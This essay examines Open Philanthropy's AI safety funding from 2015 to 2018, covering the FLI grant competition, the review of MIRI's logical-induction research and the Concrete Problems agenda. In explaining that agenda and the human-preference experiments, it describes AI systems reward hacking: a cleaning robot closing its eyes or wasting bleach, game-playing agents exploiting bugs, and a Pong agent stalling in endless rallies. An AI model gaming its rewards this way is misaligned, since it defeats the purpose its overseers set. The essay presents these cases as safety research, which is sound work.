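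The range of winners gives the statement some support. FLI funded lawyers and ethicists, a study of how automated traders might destabilise financial markets, and work on keeping weapons under human control. It also funded both sides of a technical dispute, which a panel devoted to MIRI's way of thinking would probably not have done. Benja Fallenstein of MIRI received $250,000 to look for mathematical foundations for well-behaved AI, and Bas Steunebrink of the Swiss laboratory IDSIA received $196,650 for a rival approach. In his summary, Steunebrink dismissed attempts to prove a self-modifying machine safe, saying that they rested on unrealistic assumptions and ran into logical paradoxes. He proposed testing the machine's behaviour as it gained experience.

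A panel can fund many subjects and still favour its friends within each one, so breadth alone cannot rule out favouritism. Four of the 37 awards had an institutional tie on Open Philanthropy's list: the Oxford-Cambridge centre, two MIRI projects and one project from the Centre for Effective Altruism. Together they received about $1.9 million, or 29% of the total. Most of that went to the centre, whose $1.5 million was 22% of the total, close to the 20% that FLI had planned to spend on policy. Any advantage for FHI probably came from the terms of the call, since few other institutions in 2015 could have proposed a centre on the long-term policy of AI.

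MIRI received two awards, although FLI had promised in its *Grants F.A.Q* (2015) to invite at most one full proposal from each "closely associated group of applicants". FLI presumably treated Fallenstein's project and AI Impacts as separate groups because they had different leaders and subjects.

The review panel offered some protection because FLI, not Open Philanthropy, assembled it. FLI counted 16 grant reviewers. It said the outside experts in the first round were mostly professors, with some people from industry. It kept their names secret, as scientific funders normally do, which lets reviewers be frank but prevents outsiders from checking their ties. Open Philanthropy learned through its technical advisors that some applicants were worried about the panel's composition, but it did not explain what worried them.

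Six policy and strategy projects won grants, although Open Philanthropy thought in 2017 that it would probably not have funded them directly. This is further evidence against the idea that it steered the awards to its own taste. It also said that deep learning was somewhat under-represented. In the published summaries, deep learning is named as the subject or main method of only two of the 37 projects. Fuxin Li of the Georgia Institute of Technology received $121,642 to study when a deep network is likely to be wrong, and Kaj Sotala received $20,000, the smallest award, to explore whether such networks could learn moral concepts. Together they received about 2% of the money, even though deep learning was one of the technologies that had persuaded Karnofsky to take the risks seriously. A machine learning advisor who was promoting his own field would have steered more money to deep learning.

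Open Philanthropy suspected that small budgets were partly to blame. On the advice of its first-round reviewers, FLI had emailed the finalists that a $250,000 project was much more likely to succeed than a $500,000 one, and that a $100,000 project was even more likely to. Several applicants told Open Philanthropy they were considering withdrawing, but they stayed in. Some strong proposals from leading institutions did drop out between the rounds, though Open Philanthropy never discussed the reasons with those applicants. Ten of the 32 project grants were for less than $100,000, the bottom of the advertised range.

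Small grants can favour insiders even when every reviewer is fair. A busy laboratory has little reason to write a long proposal for a grant too small to support one graduate student, but someone already committed to AI safety will apply anyway. Open Philanthropy later counted eight awards to people or organisations in the effective altruism community that were somewhat likely to have done similar work without the competition.

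A proper test for favouritism would compare the success rates of equally good applicants with and without ties. About 12% of all applicants won. Outsiders cannot calculate the rate for those with ties, because Open Philanthropy said it could not share the rejected proposals, and it released no notes of its conversations with applicants and researchers. It also did not identify the 11 proposals that Amodei backed. A higher success rate among applicants with ties would not necessarily show favouritism, since people who had worked on AI safety for years should have written more relevant proposals. The available evidence shows no favouritism, but it could not reveal a modest amount.

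### Results and lessons

Open Philanthropy published its assessment a year and a half after the projects began. It wrote that six of the eight projects near the cut-off had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. Dewey thought that four of the 37 projects were particularly likely to help the field grow. He thought another nine were promising enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself, and they seemed unlikely to have happened without the competition. He had little confidence in these judgments because nobody had evaluated the projects in depth.

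FLI reported that grantees had produced 43 peer-reviewed papers and organised or attended 87 workshops, but many of the researchers would have written papers and gone to workshops anyway. Open Philanthropy thought Steinhardt's workshop at a major machine learning conference in 2016 was good for the field, and noted that he was one of its own technical advisors. It believed its money had added little to the general benefits of the competition, which would have gone ahead without it. Lempel thought taking part had been worth the money but was less sure it had been worth his time, which was scarcer.

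In 2015 Open Philanthropy drew two main lessons. It had misunderstood when FLI would announce the grants, and it blamed itself for not stating its expectations. It also decided that in future competitions it would ask people from the relevant academic field to comment on the application process and on messages to applicants before these went out. This was a sensible response to the trouble over budgets, but it let outsiders comment only on the procedure, not on which research to fund.

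FLI had funded multi-year projects through a series of one-year grants. By 2017, Open Philanthropy also thought that true multi-year grants would make it easier for researchers to plan and hire. It had also come to think that professors such as Russell had more influence over government funders than it had assumed. The US National Science Foundation had contacted Russell, partly because of FLI's open letter, and he had argued for including similar language in one of its calls for proposals.

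FLI had warned applicants that it would not fund existing research repackaged to fit the theme. Even so, the competition left Open Philanthropy more worried about academics who nominally addressed safety while continuing what they would have done anyway. Of the competition's lessons, this one had the most bearing on who should judge AI safety research, because spotting such a proposal takes a reviewer who knows both the applicant's field and the safety problem. In 2015 there were few such people outside the circle.

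## The 2016 review of MIRI's research

Unlike academics who addressed safety only in name, MIRI's staff clearly cared about value alignment. But they worked outside academia on mathematics that fitted no established subfield, and very few people understood both the mathematics and the reason for doing it. In 2016 Open Philanthropy had to decide whether this work was worth about $1.5 million a year.

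### Agent Foundations and a distant digit of pi

Agent Foundations rests on the claim that researchers can do groundwork now that will make later AI systems easier to align. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* describes three challenges. According to the agenda, the one with the most questions that researchers can already work on is highly reliable agent design, which means designing an agent that reliably pursues some set of goals and behaves as intended even in situations its programmers never foresaw. The other two are making systems that tolerate their designers' mistakes and giving them the right goals.

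Soares (2016) explained in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* that MIRI's researchers imagined designing an aligned AI, with a computer the size of Jupiter if necessary, and looked for obstacles that they did not know how to overcome even then. They did not usually start from an imagined disaster and work backwards.

One such obstacle is logical uncertainty, the question of how strongly to believe a claim whose truth or falsity follows from what one already knows but would take too long to work out. In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), an outside reviewer gave the example of the claim that the digit of pi in place 10^100 is a 7. Nobody has computed that digit, and a sensible person would put the probability at about 1/10, since there are ten possible digits and no reason to favour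 any of them.

Ordinary probability theory does not permit this answer, because it gives probability 1 to any statement that follows from the axioms and 0 to any that contradicts them. Every digit of pi follows from the definition of pi, so the claim must have probability 1 or 0, and a reasoner who follows the rules must know which. The theory can represent uncertainty due to missing information but not due to limited computing time.

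A relaxed version of the theory should keep its useful parts. For example, the digit must be exactly one of the numbers from 0 to 9, so the probabilities of those ten claims should add up to 1. According to Soares, two MIRI papers from 2016 each achieved one desirable property. "Inductive Coherence" gave a method whose probabilities satisfy logical relations like this one before anybody knows which claim is true. "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays" gave a method that learns from patterns. After seeing enough digits of pi, it should assign the same probability to a distant digit being a 5 as to its being a 3. The simple ways of getting these two properties conflicted, and MIRI's attempts to combine them led to a result called logical induction.

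Soares used logic because mathematicians already had good tools for writing down claims such as "this program outputs 7", not because he expected practical AI systems to run on it. But he did expect any very capable AI to reason about computations it could not finish, and he doubted people could make such reasoning reliable without a theory of how it should work.

### The market in mathematical claims

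Scott Garrabrant and his colleagues at MIRI defined good reasoning under logical uncertainty by comparing it to a market. A share in the claim "this digit is a 7" pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false, so the share's price, between $0 and $1, serves as the claim's probability. Every day a theorem prover proves a few more claims, and the market sets new prices.

The traders are computer programs that buy and sell based on the prices. Each must be efficiently computable, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses never exceed some fixed sum while its possible winnings grow without limit, where "possible" means consistent with everything the theorem prover has proved so far. A market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

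Suppose the market priced "this digit is a 7" at 20 cents for ever more distant digits of pi. A trader could sell one share, wait for the theorem prover to reveal the digit, and then sell a share in a later one. It would collect 20 cents each time and pay out $1 about one time in ten, for an average profit of 10 cents. With bets small enough to limit its losses, it could go on doing this forever. A market that meets the criterion cannot leave that opportunity open, so its prices for distant digits must approach 10 cents. (This assumes that no fast program can find a pattern in the digits of pi, which nobody has proved.)

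The same device enforces the logical relations. If the ten shares for one digit together cost $1.10, a trader can sell one of each, pay out exactly $1 and keep 10 cents with no risk. Garrabrant and his colleagues showed that an algorithm can satisfy the criterion, though theirs is far too slow to use. The criterion also concerns only the long run and does not guarantee good prices on any particular day. Open Philanthropy's reviewers had made the same complaint about the earlier papers.

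### How Open Philanthropy set up the review

Beckstead was the main investigator. He and his colleagues asked MIRI for results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy, preferably by newer staff. They wanted to know whether one more hire at MIRI would do valuable work, and to avoid older papers that Christiano might have helped to write. MIRI sent four papers and a result it had not yet written up, logical induction.

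| Work | Subject | Outside reviews | Reviews from the circle | Published reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL" (Fallenstein and Kumar) | Programs that reason about their own proofs | 1 | 2 advisors | All 3 |
| "Optimal Predictors" (Kosoy), an unfinished draft | Logical uncertainty | 2 | 2 advisors | None |
| "Inductive Coherence" (Garrabrant and others) | Logical uncertainty | 2 | 2 advisors | 2 outside, 1 advisor |
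| "Asymptotic Convergence" (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor) | Logical uncertainty | 2 | 2 advisors | 2 outside, 1 advisor |
| Logical induction, presented in person | Logical uncertainty | 0 | Christiano and Dewey | None |

Open Philanthropy said that it had commissioned eight outside reviewers, seven computer science professors and a graduate student, but its paper-by-paper counts add up to seven reviews. It published every outside review of the finished papers anonymously. Three of the four advisors let it publish their reviews anonymously too.

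Beckstead's email to Soares shows that he gave the outside reviewers and the advisors different questions. He asked the outside reviewers to judge whether the arguments were reasonable, how new and difficult the results were, and whether they improved the understanding of reasoning under computational limits. He expressly left AI risk out of their brief. They could therefore find errors, missing references and easy theorems that a sympathetic reader might overlook, but their verdicts are almost no evidence of whether the work would make AI safer. Each also seems to have read only one paper, so they could not see the clash between "Inductive Coherence" and "Asymptotic Convergence" that MIRI found interesting. Soares had told Beckstead beforehand that he counted the two papers as a single result.

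The four advisors judged how far the papers advanced MIRI's own agenda and how much further work of this kind would reduce the risks from AI. They understood the safety problem and knew how modern AI systems worked, but they were less able to detect an error they all shared, such as too much confidence that future AI would resemble current machine learning. All four had just co-written their own research agenda. One advisor's review of "Asymptotic Convergence" named approaches that did more for learning under computational limits. Papers by Christiano and Steinhardt made up much of the list, which the reviewer called "a very biased sampling of the literature".

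Dewey then spent about 100 hours trying to understand why MIRI thought its agenda mattered, and talked with its staff many times. This was the best chance of finding a good argument that had not come across in the papers. But it depended on one person's judgment and on MIRI's ability to explain itself, and Soares admitted that mathematical intuitions were very hard to pass on. Dewey had once been a research associate at MIRI and was not hostile to it.

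Finally, Beckstead, Dewey, Karnofsky and the advisors met for a day to compare impressions. Such discussions can correct misunderstandings, but they can also pull people towards a common opinion. One advisor added a better account of MIRI's reasoning to a review after talking with other reviewers. Another had written "I agree with Paul Christiano's take" on whether a problem was real, so the advisors' opinions were not fully independent even before the meeting.

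### What the reviewers found

The outside reviewer was impressed by the reflection paper, which deals with software that installs a new version of itself only after checking a proof that the new version is acceptable. Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems show that a powerful logical system cannot prove its own consistency, so a program cannot simply trust proofs in its own logic. Fallenstein and Kumar got around this with a tower of assumptions, in which a system that can survive *n* rounds of updates approves a successor that can survive *n* − 1. The reviewer thought about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. But Fallenstein and Kumar had not tried the method on a real self-updating program.

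"Inductive Coherence" and "Asymptotic Convergence" fared much worse. One outside reviewer of "Inductive Coherence" saw no reason why its chosen properties were the right ones. The algorithm's running time grew double-exponentially, and anyone who stopped it early couldn't tell how close it was to its final answer. The reviewer, who disclosed working on a related topic, also said that MIRI's researchers were smart but had "no real computer science sensibilities".

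An advisor's objection to the same paper had more bearing on safety. The advisor argued that a system can miss some patterns and still be safe if its uncertainty is well calibrated, but that a system meeting the paper's criterion may be dangerous, because the criterion lets it be certain of something it has not proved as long as it would correct itself with more computing time. The advisor preferred work on the faults of existing systems, and gave the example of a common training method that made programs overestimate their prospects until researchers corrected it.

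The two reviewers of "Asymptotic Convergence" found gaps in the proofs, and one doubted that the main theorem had been established. That reviewer thought an expert could reproduce the results in a couple of weeks, while the other thought a competent graduate student could do so in a day or two. They also disagreed about the paper's novelty. One said that no one else had considered unlimited delays, but the other cited earlier work that covered them.

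Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress on Agent Foundations, and that the agenda had little potential to reduce the risks from AI compared with other research it might support. It called the second conclusion particularly tentative. It summarized the advisors' discussion as finding that the total output matched what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Seven people had written the four papers. The comparison is about the quantity and difficulty of the work, and even a short, easy theorem can be very important.

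The advisors largely agreed that MIRI's research was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning. This did not rule out the agenda being useful if AI took longer or came from another method. Some advisors thought versions of the research could have significant value if MIRI pursued them effectively.

Christiano tended to be the most optimistic. Open Philanthropy noted that he had thought about the subject longest and suggested that he might understand the value alignment problem more deeply than the others. Excluding his joint papers from the sample could not remove any sympathy he had for his former collaborators at MIRI, but by 2016 he was pursuing a different approach, based on machine learning, and had no obvious reason to favor theirs. He was also the only advisor who had heard the presentation of logical induction, which is a simpler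 explanation for at least part of the difference.

### MIRI's predictions and its reply

Before the reviews began, Beckstead asked Soares to predict the results. This was a good idea because it made it harder for either side to explain them away afterwards. Soares warned that he had not thought very hard about his figures.

| Work | Soares's forecast for outside reviewers (bad / indifferent / good) | Outcome |
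|---|---|---|
| "Inductive Coherence" | 20% / 60% / 20% | Two unenthusiastic reviews |
| "Asymptotic Convergence" | 35% / 57% / 8% | Two negative reviews |
| "Optimal Predictors" | 40% / 35% / 25% | Reviews unpublished; "very mixed" overall, according to Open Philanthropy |
| "Proof-Producing Reflection" | 25% / 65% / 10% | One very favourable review |

He was right about the two 2016 papers and too pessimistic about the reflection paper. He had also said that he would be quite surprised if reviewers found serious technical flaws. When one reviewer reported problems in the proofs of "Asymptotic Convergence", he conceded that the argument was "a bit lax". His colleague Jessica Taylor published clarifications that he said confirmed the disputed steps.

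MIRI also predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress, because they would not have enough time to discuss the work with its authors. If that was true, bad reviews were weak evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that a worthwhile result leaves a reviewer unimpressed 80% of the time and a worthless one does so 95% of the time. One unimpressed reviewer then multiplies the odds that the result is worthwhile by 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84, and four judging independently would roughly halve them. Open Philanthropy accepted that the problem was real but saw no compelling alternative way to measure progress, beyond the long conversations it was already having with MIRI and other safety researchers.

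When it announced the grant, MIRI (2016) called the reviews "generally negative" and the criticisms reasonable. It replied that the two criticised papers had been steps in the right direction because they led directly to logical induction. If the reviewers could not see this, MIRI said, either it had explained itself badly or the papers' importance was hard to judge from the papers alone.

Soares thought his deeper disagreement with the advisors was mostly about questions that a review of five mathematical results could not settle. He agreed that people would probably not have a principled understanding of how the first smarter-than-human systems reasoned, but thought that making such systems safe without it would be much harder than the advisors expected. He also thought basic research could do more than they believed to change which kind of AI came first. He did not object to work on the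 faults of existing systems, but expected ordinary machine learning researchers to do it without MIRI's help.

### Dewey's assessment in 2017

Open Philanthropy had promised to write more about its doubts, and Dewey published his own view in 2017. His best version of MIRI's case was that some advanced systems would be impossible to correct once they became capable enough, that even minor mistakes in their design could be catastrophic, and that people without a satisfying account of how an AI should reason would make many such mistakes. He agreed with much of this but doubted that highly reliable agent design would produce an account that applied to real systems.

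He could find no case where a complete set of axioms for an AI system had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a problem in that system. The nearest example was AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. It did not seem to have been applicable to real systems, although two accomplished researchers had told him it inspired them. He also thought a promising agenda would have attracted more strong advocates among AI researchers. His technical advisors' assessment was probably his biggest single piece of evidence on this point.

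Given these doubts, he estimated about a 20% chance that the work would significantly help people build aligned AI if it reached maturity while little other alignment research took place. He lowered this to about 10% because he thought AI systems could learn to reason from human examples and feedback, an idea he took largely from Christiano. He did not go as low as 1% because thoughtful people at MIRI disagreed with him.

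Dewey gave a good argument against his own reliance on advocates. He believed that MIRI had made a very significant advance in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, but few professional philosophers had taken it up, which he blamed on social dynamics and poor communication. He did not think the same explanation applied to the AI researchers, because Open Philanthropy's reviewers had described MIRI's papers accurately and sometimes praised them.

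Soares replied that MIRI did not need an AI's code to be free of bugs or proven safe. He compared the mistakes he feared to an early decision about how the C programming language marks the end of a piece of text, which was still causing security holes decades later. He cited the work of Bayes, Shannon and Turing as examples of useful theory. The dispute was therefore about whether logical induction was more like Bayes's theorem, which machine learning researchers use constantly, or AIXI, which they mostly do not use.

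A commenter on Dewey's post objected that Christiano's approach might look better than MIRI's only because far fewer people had criticised it. Christiano answered that his proposals were concrete enough to criticise, since he was already writing code for them. The same commenter pointed out that all four advisors either had a background in machine learning or favoured an approach based on it, and named several people outside MIRI who knew its research well. Another commenter could think of nobody outside MIRI more familiar with its work than Christiano. Open Philanthropy could easily have added someone from the first commenter's list. That person would probably have been sympathetic to MIRI, but several of the existing reviewers were already sympathetic to machine learning.

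### Half a million dollars instead of three million

Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI about $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI stop prioritizing fundraising and hire as fast as it could. It rejected this option mainly because of the doubts about Agent Foundations, and in August 2016 it chose to give $500,000 for one year.

Beckstead, Dewey and Karnofsky thought they could defend any amount from zero to $1.5 million a year, and chose the one that best signalled their attitude. That amount was about a quarter of MIRI's annual budget of roughly $2 million, and similar to what Open Philanthropy expected to give good, though not the best, academic researchers.

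Open Philanthropy's reasons for giving MIRI any money were mostly independent of the papers. MIRI had written about value alignment in depth as early as 2001, when hardly anyone else did, and the advisors and decision-makers generally agreed that it deserved some support for that. MIRI brought new people into the field without drawing them away from the leading laboratories. It had begun a second agenda on machine learning, which the reviewers had not examined because very little work on it existed. MIRI's staff had given a lot of time to the review, and Open Philanthropy thought this merited some payment. Open Philanthropy also counted MIRI's agreement with its own values in MIRI's favour.

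Open Philanthropy's uncertainty about its verdict also counted in favor of a grant. Traditional funders were unlikely to support this research, so nobody else would make up for the mistake if Open Philanthropy had misjudged it. This argument is sound for a modest grant, but a funder could use it to justify supporting any unpopular project it does not understand. Open Philanthropy set a limit by announcing that it was unlikely to keep renewing the grant after two or three years without a stronger case for the research. That case could be a more persuasive and more easily checked argument for the agenda's relevance, impressive results in machine learning, or some other new benefit.

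The review also criticized MIRI's communication as undiplomatic and said this had made some mainstream researchers more dismissive of value alignment, or afraid to be associated with it. It noted that only one member of MIRI's research staff, a recent hire, had much practical experience with machine learning.

With more favourable reviews, MIRI would probably have received up to three times as much money per year. The largely negative technical judgment reduced the grant, but Open Philanthropy still made one because it viewed MIRI favourably as an organisation.

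### One endorsement, then a committee

Open Philanthropy renewed the grant in October 2017, sooner than planned, with $3.75 million over three years. The annual amount, $1.25 million, was two and a half times the 2016 grant and close to the sum it had rejected. Open Philanthropy now aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget.

The decision was largely due to one very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher whom Open Philanthropy did not name. The reviewer was interested in AI safety and was regarded as outstanding in the machine learning community and by at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisors. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone with comparable qualifications who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. It was also less worried that a large grant would look like an outsized endorsement, because it had made several other grants in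 the field by then.

Open Philanthropy was still sceptical, given the balance of its advisors' opinions. It claimed only that there was now a much more robust case that MIRI's research had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". An outsider's opinion had changed the size of a grant even though the people in Open Philanthropy's own circle leaned the other way, which is evidence against the charge of insularity.

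Giving so much weight to one person was also more reasonable than it sounds. If most reviewers will be unimpressed by good and bad work alike, a funder learns much more from an enthusiast than from a sceptic. In the illustrative figures above, an enthusiastic reviewer appears 20% of the time when the work is worthwhile and 5% of the time when it is not, so one such review multiplies the odds that the work is worthwhile by four. A funder looking for a small chance of a very large benefit should pay attention to such a review.

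The calculation assumes that the funder did not keep asking until someone said yes. If one excellent researcher in 20 would admire a clever but useless theorem, a funder who consults 20 of them has a 64% chance of finding at least one admirer. Open Philanthropy did not say how many people it had asked about logical induction, and it did not publish the review, although it had published nine reviews of the earlier papers. An outsider can't tell whether the reviewer thought logical induction would help make AI safe or only that it was very good mathematics. Open Philanthropy had said it had difficulty judging technical quality, and in 2016 it had also asked for a better case for relevance.

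The reviewer's credibility also rested partly on an advisor's opinion. That opinion did not determine what the reviewer would say, and the reviewer's wider reputation was an independent check. But Open Philanthropy would presumably have given less weight to an equally enthusiastic mathematician whom none of the advisors thought highly of, or who had no interest in AI safety. The renewal therefore showed that Open Philanthropy was open to dissent, but from someone its circle had reason to trust. This is a sensible way to choose an expert when few exist, but it does little to help people with unfamiliar backgrounds be heard.

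Open Philanthropy changed its method again for its next grant, in February 2019. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) records $2,652,500 over two years, including money added that November, on top of the 2017 grant. It lists the Committee for Effective Altruism Support as the investigator and attributes the amount to the committee's aggregated judgments. Open Philanthropy's view of the basic arguments for and against MIRI had changed little. In 2020 it recommended another $7,703,750, which brought its general support for MIRI since 2016 to about $14.6 million.

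MIRI's researchers had meanwhile continued with the agenda. In 2019 Abram Demski and Garrabrant described parts of it more fully under the name "embedded agency", the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about.

A committee's decision depends less on any one person's enthusiasm than the 2017 decision did, but the reasoning is harder to follow. In 2016 readers could see the reviewers' objections, MIRI's forecasts and replies, and the reasons for choosing one sum over another. The 2019 page gives a total and names the committee, but it doesn't reassess the research or explain how the members arrived at their figures.

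## The machine learning safety agenda and the grants to universities, 2016 to 2018

In June 2016, two months before Open Philanthropy settled on its first grant to MIRI, its four technical advisors and two other researchers published a research agenda of their own. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) described five ways in which a machine learning system can cause unintended harm, and suggested experiments that researchers could begin at once. Of the advisors, Amodei and Olah worked at Google Brain, Google's deep learning group, Steinhardt at Stanford and Christiano at Berkeley. Their co-authors were Dan Mané, also at Google Brain, and John Schulman at OpenAI.

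Within days, Karnofsky (2016) recommended the paper in an Open Philanthropy blog post with the same title. He wrote that four of its authors, whom he did not name, were friends and technical advisors of Open Philanthropy. He recommended it to anyone who wanted to know how tractable the risks were and what sort of research Open Philanthropy would be most excited to fund. In the acknowledgements, the authors thanked Karnofsky, Beckstead and Dewey, who had all discussed the work with them. Open Philanthropy had also put money into the 2015 competition, and Christiano drew on his grant from it while he worked on the paper.

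### Five problems and a cleaning robot

Amodei and colleagues wanted to explain accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that results from poor design rather than bad intentions. They sorted accidents by where the design goes wrong. A designer may write down the wrong goal, know the right goal but be unable to check often enough whether the system is meeting it, or give the system the right goal but train it badly. Their running example was an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

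If a designer rewards a robot only for moving a box across a room, the robot will probably knock over a vase in its path, because the reward does not mention vases. Amodei and colleagues called this a negative side effect. The designer could add a penalty for breaking the vase, but nobody can list everything in an office that a robot might damage. A general penalty for changes to the room would also give the robot a reason to stop other people from changing anything. The designer could instead penalize only differences from how the room would have looked if the robot had done nothing, but would then have to define "doing nothing" for a robot halfway through carrying a heavy box.

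Reward hacking means earning a reward in a way that defeats its purpose. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess can close its eyes. If its designer rewards it for using bleach, because thorough cleaning uses a lot of bleach, the robot may pour the bleach down the drain. Some programs had already hacked their rewards by learning to win video games through bugs.

Scalable oversight is the problem of training a system to pursue goals that take too much effort to check often. The cleaning robot, for example, should throw away a sweet wrapper but keep a mobile phone. The surest way to tell rubbish from lost property is to ask the people in the office, but they will soon tire of the questions, so the robot needs to learn easier ways to predict their answers. As a first experiment, Amodei and colleagues suggested showing a program its reward on a random 10% of its attempts and checking whether it learned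 nearly as fast as one that always saw its reward.

Safe exploration is the problem of letting a robot learn by trial and error without causing a disaster. A cleaning robot should experiment with ways of mopping but never put a wet mop into an electrical socket. Engineers usually prevent such accidents with fixed rules, such as one that makes a robot helicopter climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. These rules work only if the engineers know the dangers in advance.

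The last problem, distributional shift, arises when a system meets conditions that differ from those of its training. Harsh cleaning products that worked on a factory floor could do a lot of damage in an office. Failures are worst when the system is confident in its mistakes. A speech recogniser trained on clean recordings does badly on noisy ones and often assigns high confidence to its wrong answers, so Amodei and colleagues proposed building one that could detect when it was likely to be wrong.

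Some of this overlapped with MIRI's interests, and Amodei and colleagues credited MIRI with earlier work on several of the same questions, "albeit at a more philosophical level". The main difference was that MIRI's researchers looked for what they could not design even with unlimited computing power, while the advisors looked for what goes wrong in systems that people can already build. In the announcement on Google's research blog, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah (2016) called most earlier discussion of the subject "very hypothetical and speculative".

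The advisors' method had a large practical advantage, because an experiment on a toy robot can visibly fail within months. But it was based on current technology, and solving the five problems for an office robot might not help with a system far more capable than the people supervising it. Amodei and colleagues believed their kind of research would help with both short-term and long-term risks, which was plausible, but they could not show it.

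The agenda's breadth caused another difficulty. Safe exploration already had a sizable literature, so a professor could work on one of the five problems without changing direction, which is what had worried Open Philanthropy after the 2015 competition. Sorting accidents by technical cause also leaves no obvious place for cases in which a company knows about a fault and sells the system anyway. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compared three of the five problems with real cases to look for what such a framework misses.

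### Learning a goal from comparisons

A year later, two of the advisors, Christiano and Amodei, helped test an approach to scalable oversight. The 2016 paper had suggested training a model to predict the reward from a limited number of real evaluations, then using its predictions the rest of the time. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) built such a system in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. By then Christiano and Amodei were at OpenAI, and three of their co-authors, including Jan Leike, were at DeepMind. Amodei had joined OpenAI in the summer of 2016, according to an interview by the Future of Life Institute (2016).

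Their method is a form of reward learning, which trains an AI system on a goal inferred from human judgments instead of one written by hand. It suits tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but can't specify or demonstrate it. For example, most people can tell whether a robot has scrambled an egg well, but it is not clear how to write this as a formula over the robot's sensor readings.

The system has three parts, which run at the same time:

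1. An agent acts in a simulated world and adjusts its behaviour to earn as much reward as possible, according to the current reward model.
2. A person watches pairs of short clips of the agent and says which clip is better, or that they are equally good, or that comparing them is impossible.
3. The reward model, a neural network, adjusts itself to fit the person's answers.

The reward model gives a number to each moment of a clip and adds the numbers up. If the totals for two clips are R₁ and R₂, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip is

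P(first clip preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

where exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. If the totals are 2 and 1, then exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) about 2.72, and the probability is 7.39/10.11, or about 0.73. Equal totals give 0.5. Only the difference matters, so totals of 102 and 101 also give 0.73. Christiano and colleagues compared this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings predicts who will win.

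Training then adjusts the network's weights to reduce the total loss over all comparisons, which brings its predictions closer to people's answers. The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the clip the person chose. In the example, the loss is about 0.31 if the person chooses the first clip and 1.31 if the person chooses the second, which the network rated less likely. Because people sometimes press the wrong button even when the better clip is obvious, Christiano and colleagues also assumed that 10% of answers were random, which lowers the 0.73 in the example to about 0.71.

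The method needed little human time. Contractors compared clips of one or two seconds and usually answered in three to five seconds, so each task took between 30 minutes and five hours of their time. They gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons nearly matched agents given the true reward. Christiano and colleagues also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, a task for which nobody had written a reward, with 900 comparisons in less than an hour.

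The results on seven Atari video games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were more mixed. The agent trained on human answers never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because the short clips confused the viewers. On the racing game Enduro, it did better than the standard method trained on the true score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car. Every result with human feedback comes from a single run, and some of the feedback, including all of it for the backflip, came from the researchers. The experiments showed that the method could work with little human feedback, but its reliability was less certain.

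For safety, one failure and its fix matter more than the scores. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points in Pong but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. It had exploited a gap in the reward model, a form of reward hacking in which the reward is learned rather than written by hand. Collecting new comparisons throughout training prevented much of this.

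The original rewards for the robotics tasks penalised large torques (twisting forces), but Christiano and colleagues removed this penalty because a person watching a video cannot see torque. This was reasonable in an experiment, but it shows that a system trained this way can learn only the preferences that people express about what they see. If it does harm out of view, or does something too complicated for the viewer to follow, the comparisons will not count against it.

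### Dewey's programme

In his 2017 talk, Dewey named two research priorities, reward learning and reliability, which he said had come out of conversations with MIRI, FHI, academics and Open Philanthropy's technical advisors. In reward learning, he wanted a system to keep refining its estimate of what people want, and to act conservatively when it was unsure and the stakes were high. The 2017 experiments covered only part of this. The system asked for feedback on clips for which its reward models gave different predictions, but it did not make the agent more cautious in those cases. Reliability meant that a system trained in a limited range of situations should not behave very differently in new ones.

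Both priorities were part of a plan to build a field. Dewey thought a good outcome was much more likely if good researchers had spent years thinking about transformative AI and criticising each other's work than if it arrived by surprise. Open Philanthropy could not run repeated trials of the long-term future to see which grants helped, but it could measure whether the number of people in the field was growing. Dewey admitted that growth might be the wrong thing to aim for.

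He put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at more than 10%. A major test for each activity was whether it would be useful if AI as capable as people arrived within about 20 years. This test favoured machine learning over Agent Foundations, for the reason the advisors had given in 2016.

Dewey thought that funding universities made sense even for someone worried about the next 20 years. Academic careers develop slowly, but a doctoral student who could already build machine learning systems, and who started thinking about alignment right away, was in his view one of the fastest ways to gain a new expert. He also thought money could solve a specific problem. Professors need interested students, students need a professor to supervise them, and both need workshops where they can meet, so none of these is likely to appear first without help.

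Some of the researchers Dewey spoke to expected alignment problems to be solved as a normal part of making AI work, while others saw many open problems that nobody knew how to make progress on. Most were somewhere in between. Dewey was highly uncertain himself, but he reasoned that little would be lost if Open Philanthropy built the field and the problems turned out to be easy.

He took what he called a personal, hands-on approach to academic grants because Open Philanthropy's interests were slightly unusual and hard to communicate. He and his colleagues talked at length with professors and students about where their interests overlapped. Percy Liang, a machine learning professor, received $25,000 in March 2017 to spend significant time on Open Philanthropy's investigation of his research group, according to Good Ventures' *Stanford University — Percy Liang Planning Grant* (2017). In May,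 Liang received $1,337,600 over four years for himself and three graduate students, according to Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang* (2017).

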